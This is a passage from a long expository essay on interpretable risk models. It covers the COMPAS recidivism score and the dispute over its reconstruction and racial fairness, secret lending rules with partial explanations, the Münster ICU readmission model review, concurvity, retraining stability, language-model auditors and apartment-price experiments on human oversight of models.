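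ProPublica also compared the score's errors by race. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected ProPublica's conclusion that the score was racially biased.

ProPublica's reporters needed two years of records for each person, so they should have dropped everyone the county scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that they had kept 998 people scored after that date who reoffended. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It barely changes the error rates, which are calculated separately for people who reoffended and people who did not. Many researchers, including ProPublica's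 critics, had used the files since 2016, but Barenstein seems to have been the first to plot the screening dates and notice the error.

### Reading the age effect off the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues wanted to recover part of the formula. Their method relies on the scores having no random scatter, since a computer program produces them. They assumed that COMPAS adds up separate terms, and that every term except the two for age is zero or more. The lowest score at any age then belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and whose other terms are all zero. On a plot of scores against age, the lower edge of the points therefore shows the effect of age. Unlike a regression, this works even when most of the other inputs are missing.

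If the formula in the guide were exact, the edge would be a straight line. Instead, it flattened with age.

| Score | Age range | Change per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General | Over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violent | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
| Violent | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Violent | Over 48 | −0.026 |

These changes are in the raw score, which the company converts to the 1-to-10 scale by comparing each person with a local population.

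ProPublica's regression used three age bands, which treats defendants aged 25 and 45 as the same age. On the reconstructed curve, the general score falls by about 0.87 between those ages. The median age was 27 for Black defendants in the county and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within each band, the regression would have counted part of the effect of age as an effect of race.

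The critics also made a mistake about age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote in the preprint of their paper that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published table lists the three age bands, so any reader could see the error, and the journal version describes the bands correctly.

To test whether COMPAS depends on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each general score and tried to predict what remained. Adding race to a linear model reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562, and adding it to three more flexible models reduced their errors by similarly small amounts. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

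A weak effect in this sense can still matter. Suppose the data consist of two equal-sized racial groups and race is unrelated to the other inputs. Accounting for a gap of $g$ points between the groups then reduces the squared error by $g^2/4$. Here the reduction is $0.573^2 - 0.562^2 = 0.0125$, so $g$ is about 0.22. For someone under 33, that equals the effect of being four years younger. The analysis gives good reason to doubt ProPublica's regression, but it does not show that Black and white defendants with the same age and record get the same score.

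### What the reconstruction left open

The age curve is right only if, at most ages, the data include someone whose subscales are all at their lowest values. Rudin and colleagues could check this for most of the criminal records, but they had none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use. They say only the designers of COMPAS could verify the result.

They had less success with criminal history. After they removed the effect of age, a person's prior charges explained surprisingly little of the general score. A criminologist would question a risk score that hardly used criminal history, but problems with the researchers' data could also explain the result.

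In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote and answer a reply by two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza. The company said that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges, and that one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, the lower edge became somewhat clearer, so part of the puzzling result probably came from measuring an input differently from the company.

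Northpointe also called the formula in its guide a "clearly informal description" that left out how the company transforms variables. Rudin and colleagues answered that the formula was an equation, and that practitioners and reporters would naturally read it as one. Northpointe's reply is consistent with some curve for age, but it doesn't confirm the one Rudin and colleagues described.

According to the rejoinder, Northpointe described COMPAS as logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. That would make it about as simple as the three-input stroke score. COMPAS would then be a black box only because its owner keeps it secret, and publishing the weights would be enough to make it transparent. Northpointe said agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and scoring. It was also trying to make the model public under a patent, which would let people read the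 formula without letting competitors sell it.

### Adding a fact that the score may already include

A judge usually knows things about a defendant that a risk score leaves out, but to combine them with the score, she has to know what it already includes. Suppose a score gives a defendant a 20% risk of reoffending, and that a serious current charge doubles the odds. If the score leaves out the charge, the risk is 33%, and a judge who makes no adjustment underestimates it. If the score already includes the charge, 20% is correct, and a judge who adjusts for it counts the charge twice.

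Rudin and colleagues say that the COMPAS general and violent scores leave out the current charge. They found a man with no prior crimes who was charged with kidnapping and had the lowest possible score. Northpointe holds that the current charge does not help predict future violence. A judge may disagree, or may care about the charge for reasons other than risk, but either way she has to know that the score leaves it out. ProPublica's regression would have misled her, because its coefficient of −0.311 for misdemeanours suggests that COMPAS does take the charge into account.

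In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS by a defendant named Loomis, partly because the score was only advisory and judges could discount it. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, pointed out that the judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did. A judge who wants to give credit for a new drug treatment programme, for example, needs to know how many points the score gives for age or prior arrests to decide how much the programme should count. Without that information, she can only ignore the score, follow it, or change it by guesswork.

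### A disputed answer in a parole case

Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, according to Rudin and colleagues. He noticed a wrong entry on his form only after the decision. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the entry had affected his score.

Rodríguez knew which answer he disputed but not its weight, so he could not tell whether correcting it would be enough to change his score from, say, a 7 to a 6. The American transplant programmes, by contrast, had the formula for their kidney estimates, so they could recalculate old ones without the race term.

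People can enter wrong data even when a formula is public. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which the scoring system was simple and open, but someone entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. A form with fewer entries is less likely to contain a mistake. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 75% for 137 entries, 23% for 26, and 3% for three.

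The paper also lists people with long records and low violent scores, including one with 22 arrests, 40 charges and a score of 1. Rudin and colleagues suspect that staff entered the wrong data. The mistake could instead be in the researchers' records. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that 3.75% had a score matched to the wrong criminal record. At that rate, about 440 of the 11,757 defendants would have the wrong record.

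### A rule with three conditions

The rejoinder gives an example of a transparent alternative. It predicts that a person will be arrested again if at least one of these is true:

- He is a man aged 19 or 20.
- The person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences, at any age.

A learning algorithm called CORELS found this rule. Rudin and colleagues give no accuracy figure with it, but they cite earlier work in which very simple rules predicted about as well as COMPAS and complicated machine-learning models. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) also found that a linear formula with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS.

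Matching the overall accuracy of COMPAS is not much of an achievement for a simple rule, because COMPAS is itself not very accurate. If medium and high scores are treated as predictions of a new offence, COMPAS was right for 4,716 of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's data, or 65%. Barenstein's correction hardly changes this figure. In the corrected data, 36.2% of people reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 63.8% of the time. The score does contain some information, since its scale of 1 to 10 ranked pairs of defendants correctly 66% of the time.

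In its reply to Dressel and Farid, equivant objected that they had probably built and tested their formula on the same sample, which risks overfitting. That risk is minor for a formula with two inputs fitted to thousands of cases. The company also took the result as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. But this is not a reason to buy a secret formula if one with two inputs predicts equally well.

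The rule with three conditions covers men of 19 and 20 but not of 18. It rates a woman with three prior offences as low risk at 20, high risk at 21 and low risk again at 23. No criminologist would expect risk to rise and fall with age like that, so the rule's age effect is implausible. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the rule, but present it as an example of a model that people can criticise because they can see what it does.

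### When many models are equally accurate

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin and colleagues use it to argue for simple models. If many models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple, or fair by some chosen measure.

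The argument shows that a good simple model probably exists, but doesn't guarantee it. There may be few good models for a particular task, or all of them may be complicated, and the only way to find out is to search. Equally accurate models can also treat people differently. Two models that are each right for 65% of people could disagree about as many as 70%, if they made their mistakes on different people. Someone still has to choose between them, and can't use accuracy to justify the choice to a person who would be released under only one of the models.

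The effect also limits what outsiders can learn about COMPAS. In separate work, Rudin and two other colleagues examined all the models of one type that closely imitate COMPAS. Some of these models depended on race much more than others.

### What publishing the formula would not settle

Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University agrees that transparency is important, but argues in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* that a simple public formula is not enough. Scores only inform decisions about people, and courts consider more than risk. Virginia's risk instrument has a good reputation, but *Judging Risk* found that judges there varied widely in how they used it, which supports her argument.

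A public formula also would not end the argument about racial fairness. Let $r$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of those with medium or high scores who reoffend, and $t$ the share of reoffenders who had such scores. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people with medium or high scores among those who do not reoffend, is then

$$\frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t$$

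In ProPublica's counts, $r$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, while $v$ was fairly close, at 63% and 59%. Even if $v$ and $t$ had been equal in both groups, the higher $r$ would have given Black defendants a higher false positive rate. Northpointe based its defence on measures like $v$, while ProPublica emphasised the false positive rate. An imperfect score cannot equalise all of these measures when the groups reoffend at different rates.

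Rudin and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, because the Black defendants were younger on average. Everyone can see how the rule works, but people can still disagree about whether it is fair. Rudin and colleagues say that people would at least be arguing about a known fact, that the rule uses age.

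A second difficulty is that these models learn from arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what people do. Suppose two people in different neighbourhoods each commit eight offences, and the police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The first person has four prior arrests and the second has two, so a rule that flags anyone with more than three prior arrests would flag only the first. Testing the rule on later arrests would not reveal the problem, because the first person is more likely to be arrested again. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) criticise computer scientists for using the COMPAS data to compare algorithms without considering how the justice system produces such records. Convictions may be a better measure than arrests, as Rudin and colleagues accept, but they also depend on whom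 the police arrest.

Someone who knows about policing can raise this objection to a readable rule, because the rule visibly counts prior offences. The same debate has begun about sentencing guidelines, which increase penalties for people with criminal records. The Sentencing Project's *Re-Punished for the Past* (2026) reports that this increase is greater for African Americans, and that Pennsylvania reduced the weight of criminal records in its guidelines in 2023.

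Disclosing the formula might also help people cheat, as applicants can with credit scores. A defendant who knew the weights could give the most favourable answers about work or drug use, which is a reason to avoid inputs that depend on a person's honesty. Defendants can't change their age or delete an arrest from court records, so a formula based on age and arrests leaves little to manipulate.

### Explanations that protect a secret model

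Companies also keep models secret to stop competitors from copying them. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) try to reconcile this secrecy with a person's right to an explanation, mainly in lending. Their method is for models made of simple rules, which reject an application if it meets all the conditions of at least one rule. The lender keeps the rules secret but gives each rejected applicant a reason.

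If the lender gave the exact rule, a competitor could send in invented applications and reconstruct the model from the answers. The method therefore adds conditions that are true of the applicant but not needed for the rejection. If the rule rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, a 19-year-old applicant might be told that the lender rejects people who have an income below $5,000 and are aged 20 or under. This is accurate, but it hides that older people with the same income are rejected too. A program chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible without becoming too long. Zhong and colleagues tested the method against three kinds of attack and report that it protected the model effectively.

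Such an explanation is more reliable than one from a separate model that only imitates the original, and a rejected applicant can use it to find an error in her data. But it does not reliably show which inputs the model uses. The 19-year-old may suspect age discrimination even if the model never uses age, and she cannot find out what the lender failed to consider. An expert who collected many of these explanations would also struggle to separate the real conditions from the added ones, because the method is designed to make that difficult.

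## Hospital readmission: models with too many terms to review easily

A model built at University Hospital Münster in Germany predicts which intensive-care patients will get worse soon after they move to an ordinary ward. Unlike COMPAS, whose owner hides the formula, this model was fully visible to the doctors, but it had 85 graphs to review. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, describe how they built the model and how a small team reviewed it term by term. Few projects include such a review. The paper cites a survey of 42 studies on explainable AI in health records, in which only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results.

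The data came from 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019. After 891 of them (5.7%), the patient died or returned to intensive or intermediate care within three days.

### From 169 variables to 85 graphs

The hospital's records yielded 169 usable variables, and much of the data consisted of repeated measurements. Because an EBM needs a single number for each input, the developers summarised each repeatedly measured variable by its median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend over each of three time windows, which gave 15 inputs per variable. The model had 1,423 candidate inputs in total.

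The number of possible interaction terms grows much faster than the number of inputs, because $n$ inputs form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The pneumonia model has 1,035 possible pairs, while 169 inputs form 14,196 and 1,423 inputs form just over a million.

There were too many terms for anyone to review, so a program chose among them. It ranked them by the average size of their contribution to the score, with a limit of 80 single curves and 20 joint terms. The result had 80 curves and five joint terms.

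A senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician in charge of the department's data systems, and the model's developer then reviewed the graphs together, looking for four problems they had agreed on beforehand.

| Problem | Terms that had it | Removed at least partly because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an unfair disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects how the hospital recorded the data | 8 | 6 |
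| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear interpretation | 17 | 10 |

The team found at least one problem in 33 terms, and some terms had more than one. They removed 18 of the 33 and kept the other 15. The review took four hours, or about three minutes a term.

The team's most useful discovery involved partial thromboplastin time, which measures how quickly blood clots. One of its five curves gave patients a lower risk if their highest value in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team recognised from plots of the data that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting. The curves reflected the old procedure and would make predictions for future patients misleading, so the team removed all five.

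The team also removed all five joint terms, which ranked most important in the model. One combined age with the variation in base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance. It assigned a high risk to patients over 71.5 whose base excess varied a lot, and a low or slightly raised risk to younger patients. The doctors could read the graph but couldn't tell what it meant for treatment.

The published record is inconsistent about whether the review removed the curve for median haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. One figure presents the curve as removed, but the paper's list of terms shows the only curve for median haematocrit as kept. In the figure, risk is high between about 25% and 28.5% and low on either side, although doctors expect risk to rise as haematocrit falls.

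### What the review did to accuracy

Hegselmann and colleagues measured accuracy on data from the latest year. Besides the AUC, they used the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which depends on how many of the patients a model flags actually return. PR-AUC suits rare outcomes. Random guessing would score about 0.06 if 5.7% of patients returned.

| Model | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
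| EBM with all 1,423 curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| EBM with 80 selected curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same with five joint terms | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After the review, 67 curves | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, a black box | 0.123 | 0.665 |
| Logistic regression with 130 inputs | 0.092 | 0.587 |

They say that the review improved performance on these data, and it did compared with the 85-term model. But the 80 curves had already reached an AUC of 0.681 before the program added the five joint terms, so the improvement probably came from dropping those five. Removing the other 13 terms hardly changed the AUC and may have lowered the PR-AUC slightly, though the difference is within the variation between training periods.

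The final model did about as well as the black box, but neither was very accurate. To identify half of the patients who would return, the hospital would have to flag about nine patients for each one who returned. When Hegselmann and colleagues retrained the model on an American database, its AUC was 0.760, which they attribute mainly to better data.

### What the doctors found difficult

The team had most trouble deciding when to remove a curve. Most curves had something odd about them, so the team removed one only if the problem was clear and affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that other reviewers would often disagree about which curves to remove, but they did not test this with a second team.

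The doctors also had to read one curve at a time, whereas they normally combine many measurements over a patient's whole history. They found spreads and trends harder to judge than ordinary values. A doctor knows what a high heart rate means, but may not know how the risk should change with the spread of carbon dioxide levels over a day.

The doctors tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they relied more on the model when a curve was hard to understand. Both habits made them more likely to accept a curve. The plausibility check therefore sometimes made them less suspicious of effects they could not explain, instead of more. For example, the age curve's peak at 60 stayed in the model although nobody could explain it.

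The doctors also saw only the terms that the program had selected. Sex, where the patient was admitted from, and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure are known risk factors and were among the candidates, but none were in the final model. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that the selection may have removed important confounders, which the reviewers could not detect. These omissions would be easier to fix than the missing inputs in QRISK, because the hospital already had the data. The team could put a known risk factor back, refit the model and see which curves changed.

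### Reading 4,456 terms six at a time

The 2015 paper on pneumonia also describes a much larger model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823 from the following year. It had 4,456 terms and 3,956 inputs, including test results, earlier hospital visits and summaries of doctors' notes. Its AUC was 0.783, about the same as boosted trees and better than logistic regression, at 0.752.

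At the Münster team's pace of three minutes a term, a full review would take 223 hours, or more than five working weeks for the whole team. Caruana and colleagues did not attempt one. They suggested sorting the terms by importance, since usually only a few terms matter much. Their measures of importance included how far the AUC falls without a term and the largest contribution the term makes for any patient.

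They also sorted the terms separately for each patient, and for three patients they printed the six terms that raised the risk most. The first patient had a predicted risk of 93%. Four of this patient's six terms counted earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three months. The other two were for large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

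These six terms add 1.49 to the score. The average patient's risk was 8.9%, which is a score of −2.32, so the six terms bring the score to −0.83 and the risk to 30%. The rest of the increase, from 30% to 93%, comes from terms that the figure does not show. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain the prediction. They add that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to one patient, but reviewing 100 terms at three minutes each would take five hours.

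Many of the effects are also hard to compare with textbook knowledge. The top six terms for the second patient were all drugs used to treat cancer or manage the side effects of treatment. Doctors don't expect these drugs to cause readmission. They probably indicate how ill the patient is, so a reader has to guess the illness before judging the curve. The effect of outpatient visits is similarly hard to judge. A few recent visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it, because many such patients come in once or twice a week for dialysis.

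### When two inputs share one effect

The first patient's four counts of hospital stays overlap, because every stay in the last three months is also in the other three counts. The Münster model likewise has one curve for median blood acidity (pH) over the last day and another for the last three days. When inputs are correlated like this, the data may not determine how to divide an effect between them.

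Suppose $x_1$ is a patient's average heart rate over the last day and $x_2$ the average over the last three days, both in tens of beats above 80. Suppose also that every patient in the training data had a steady heart rate, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal. The three models below make identical predictions for these patients.

| Model's heart-rate terms | Steady patient ($x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 2$) | Patient whose rate has just risen ($x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$) |
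|---|---|---|
| $0.4x_1$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $0.2x_1 + 0.2x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $1.0x_1 - 0.6x_2$ | 0.8 | 2.4 |

A doctor who saw the graph for $x_2$ in the last model would object that a fast heart rate cannot lower the risk. If she deleted that term, the remaining one would add 1.0 for every ten beats. That is too much for patients with a steady heart rate, for whom the full model adds only 0.4. The minus sign may also be correct. The expression $1.0x_1 - 0.6x_2$ equals $0.4x_1 + 0.6(x_1 - x_2)$, so the model may be adding risk when the heart rate is rising. The doctor can judge this only by reading both graphs together.

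With curves the problem is called concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain that it arises whenever some function of one input nearly matches a sum of functions of the others. For two inputs with $h_1(x_1) = h_2(x_2)$ throughout the data, any number $\Delta$ gives an equally good pair of curves:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = [f_1(x_1) + \Delta h_1(x_1)] + [f_2(x_2) - \Delta h_2(x_2)]$$

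Setting $\Delta$ to 0.6 turns the first model in the table into the last. Real inputs rarely match exactly, so one version usually fits the data better, but perhaps only slightly. In a linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is $r$, the uncertainty of each coefficient is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is about 3 for a correlation of 0.95 and 7 for 0.99.

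Zhang and colleagues show the effect with artificial data in which the outcome depends directly on three inputs, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$. A GAM with these inputs had a typical error of 0.528. They then replaced $X_5$ with $X_3$, which has no direct effect but largely determines $X_5$. The error rose to 0.539, an increase no larger than the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the second model would find a clear curve for $X_3$ and could not tell from the test error that $X_3$ does not directly affect the outcome.

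Correlation also distorts the ranking by importance. If two inputs carry the same information, removing either one hardly lowers the AUC, so both can rank near the bottom even if they matter a lot together.

One remedy is to penalise correlation between the model's curves during training. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) adds such a penalty to the training objective, and in a test with seven inputs the penalised model found the three that mattered. Zhang and colleagues object that the penalty does not determine which inputs should be credited with an effect. When two inputs are identical, the penalised model arbitrarily uses one and drops the other. The penalty also measures only linear correlation. In another of their tests, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

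Zhang and colleagues prefer to give experts several equally accurate models and let them choose. This restores more of the experts' ability to check the model against what they know, because they can see which curves could have a different shape and fit the data equally well. But it also takes longer, since five versions of the Münster model would have 335 curves, which would take about 17 hours to review.

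Doctors could instead choose inputs they understand before training, as Hegselmann and colleagues suggest. With one curve for each of the 42 variables in the final Münster model, a review would take about two hours, and most of the overlap between time windows would disappear. Doctors could also ask about missing variables while they are still easy to add. However, leaving out an input can still bias the other curves, and doctors can't discover a pattern in a variable the model doesn't include. Hegselmann and colleagues did not test how much accuracy such a model would lose.

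### Curves that change after retraining

A hospital or company that retrains its model on new data gets a new set of graphs, and the earlier review may no longer apply. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measured how much the graphs change. They used three public car-insurance datasets with 4 to 13 inputs and 100,000 to 184,000 policyholders. The datasets had no dates, so they set aside a random 30% of the data to stand in for new customers, then trained each model without it and again with it. The drivers had not changed in between, so any change in the graphs came from chance differences in the data or from choosing the model's settings again.

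Their measure takes the vertical distance between the old and new curves at each policyholder's value, squares it, averages over policyholders and adds up the terms:

$$\text{MSS} = \sum_j \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[f_j^{\text{new}}(x_{ij}) - f_j^{\text{old}}(x_{ij})\right]^2$$

Here $j$ runs over the terms, including the joint ones, and $i$ over the $n$ policyholders. The table gives average ranks on a Belgian dataset for predicting the number of claims, their size and their total cost. A rank of 1 is best.

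| Model | Stability of the curves | Stability of the predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| GAM with smooth curves | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| EBM | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| XGBoost, a black box | – | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The smooth GAM's curves were less stable than the EBM's jagged ones. In the model for the number of claims, most of the smooth GAM's instability came from very old cars, where there was little data and the curve could vary widely. The EBM's curves also changed most where data were scarce, and many of its least stable joint terms appeared in only one of the two versions. An update could therefore replace a joint term that a reviewer had approved with an unfamiliar one.

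The curves can change without much effect on the predictions, because changes in different terms may cancel out. Two versions of a model may then give almost the same price for a policy but different explanations of that price.

Côté and Côté started the new model from the old one's predictions instead of from scratch. For EBMs, this roughly halved how much the curves moved in eight of nine tests, and usually increased the error by less than 1%. Keeping the old settings also helped in most cases, though less consistently.

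Stable graphs save reviewers time by letting them concentrate on the curves that changed. But a stable effect can still be wrong. The asthma effect, for example, appeared in several kinds of pneumonia model because the pattern was really in the data. Comparing versions can expose an effect caused by chance, but not one caused by an omitted variable. Starting a new model from the old predictions could even preserve a chance effect that new data would otherwise have corrected.

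### Replacing jagged graphs with single hills

An EBM's curve is a series of steps, some of them noise. A doctor may expect risk to rise with age but have no expectation about a small drop between 71 and 73. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that such graphs are too irregular for people to compare with domain knowledge, and proposes a model made only of simple two-input terms. The graph of each term is a single smooth hill or valley, and a program chooses which inputs to pair.

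Koike shows a version with three terms that predicts who survived the Titanic. One hill raises the score for women in first class, a valley lowers it for adults in third class, and another hill raises it for women with no siblings or spouse aboard. For one passenger, the terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives a score of −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival.

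He also compared a 15-term version with other models on six datasets, four of which appear below. Lower error and higher AUC are better.

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM, single curves only | Koike's model | EBM with joint terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Titanic (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
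| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike's model does well on bicycle rentals, where the inputs interact strongly. It uses 15 graphs, whereas an EBM may by default use five joint terms per input, or up to 78 graphs in all for that dataset's 13 inputs. For house prices, however, the error of Koike's model is 27% higher than the full EBM's, and for diabetes his model does no better than a linear one.

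The hills are easier to judge one at a time, but they can overlap. Two of the three Titanic terms raise the score for women, so neither shows the whole advantage of being female. Koike leaves concurvity between terms to future work. His training method is also sensitive to its random starting point, so he trained each model ten times and kept the version that fitted the training data best. He does not report whether the other runs chose the same pairs.

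Forcing every term into a simple shape makes a model's graphs easier to read, but readers then have to trust that nothing important has been smoothed away. An oddity in the pneumonia model's heart-rate graph exposed a quirk of the database, and a smooth curve might have hidden it. When Caruana and colleagues tried a GAM with smooth curves on the pneumonia data, it missed some of the detail in the age and temperature graphs, and its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression.

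### Language models as reviewers

A language model can help review a model with as many as 85 graphs. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues had language models read a GAM one graph at a time and then combine the results into a summary, so the whole model never had to fit into one prompt. They report that language models can flag effects that contradict their background knowledge, propose reasons for them and suggest repairs. They did not test whether the surprising effects held in new patients.

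Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran a stricter test. They trained EBMs and three other kinds of model on data from a large stroke trial, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk of a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each copy three times. It could get predictions for invented patients but had no access to graphs, so the study is only indirect evidence about reading graphs.

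The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and in 68 of those it listed the flaw first. The three failures were all on the same copy, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24, but they knew what kinds to look for. The language model's prompt also listed the three kinds of problem to report, so the result doesn't show how well it would find other kinds.

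The language model also reported lesser problems, an average of 22.5 per audit for the EBMs and 1.5 for logistic regression. Across all models, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, and 15% of all checkable reports described something the two could not find in the model. The EBMs had at most 35 terms, so reading 22 or 23 reports would save a doctor little time over reading the graphs. On models without a planted flaw, the first problem listed was often wrong too.

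The language model was much less reliable at finding new medical knowledge. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Checking the relationships against the training data beforehand raised the share to 33%, but a standard statistical search did about as well after the same check.

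Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each reported problem against the model before a person reads it. That would remove reports of effects the model does not have, and a doctor could then judge the rest. She would still have to rely on the language model to find every flaw, and it is more likely to miss flaws that are smaller or less familiar than the planted ones.

None of the planted flaws was a missing input, and the prompt included no question about missing inputs. A language model could probably name well-known risk factors that a list leaves out, as a doctor would, but this study does not measure that. It would be less likely to point out that one hospital had changed its clotting test in 2019 unless someone supplied that information.

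## Apartment prices: experiments on whether people catch a model's errors

The readers who caught QRISK's cholesterol error and the doctors who reviewed the Münster model knew their subject and were looking for faults. Most people who use a model see one prediction at a time and have to decide whether to believe it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people spot its bad predictions, in four experiments with 3,800 people in all (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018; final version 2021). In three of the four, people who saw the model's coefficients caught fewer errors. The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help, and they had registered their hypotheses before collecting any data, so they could not choose hypotheses afterwards to fit the results.

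### One model shown in four ways

For the first experiment, the team recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

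About a fifth of the participants had no model to help them. Each of the others saw one of four versions of a linear model, which had either two inputs or eight and showed its coefficients or hid them. The version with two inputs was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The eight-input version kept these three numbers and added terms for the other six facts. With one exception, the team chose apartments for which both versions predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in people's behavior therefore had to come from how the model looked.

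After practising on ten apartments, each person went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what price the model would give, saw its price, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The gap between their guess and the model's price measured how well they could predict the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the model's price measured how closely they followed it. The last two apartments had too many bathrooms for their size, and the model priced them far too high. For these two, a large gap between a person's own estimate and the model's price was meant to show that the person had noticed the error and corrected for it.

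### Ordinary apartments

The table gives the average results for the ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
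| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

As the team had expected, people who saw two coefficients were best at guessing what price the model would predict. People who saw eight were the worst, even worse than those who saw none, probably because few of them multiplied out all eight terms.

The team also expected people to follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one, but the difference was $4,000 in the other direction, well within what chance would produce. An appendix to the 2018 version compares both visible models with both hidden ones. People who saw coefficients stayed about $12,000 further from the model's price than those who did not, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The team had not registered a hypothesis about this, and the result did not reach statistical significance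 when they repeated the experiment.

People who had a model did much better than those without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predicted prices, which were off by about $180,000 on average for these ten apartments.

Manhattan prices might have confused people who lived elsewhere, so the team ran a second experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones. The main results were the same.

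### Two apartments with too many bathrooms

The team invented the odder of the two unusual apartments, which has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicts a price of $1.5 million. With one bathroom it would predict $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms that take space from the other rooms.

People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, by an average of about $37,000 (calculated from the test results in the 2018 appendix). This is a small effect, about a fifth of the standard deviation (the typical spread between people). In the second experiment, where the model's price was $150,000, the difference was about $7,000, or a third of the standard deviation.

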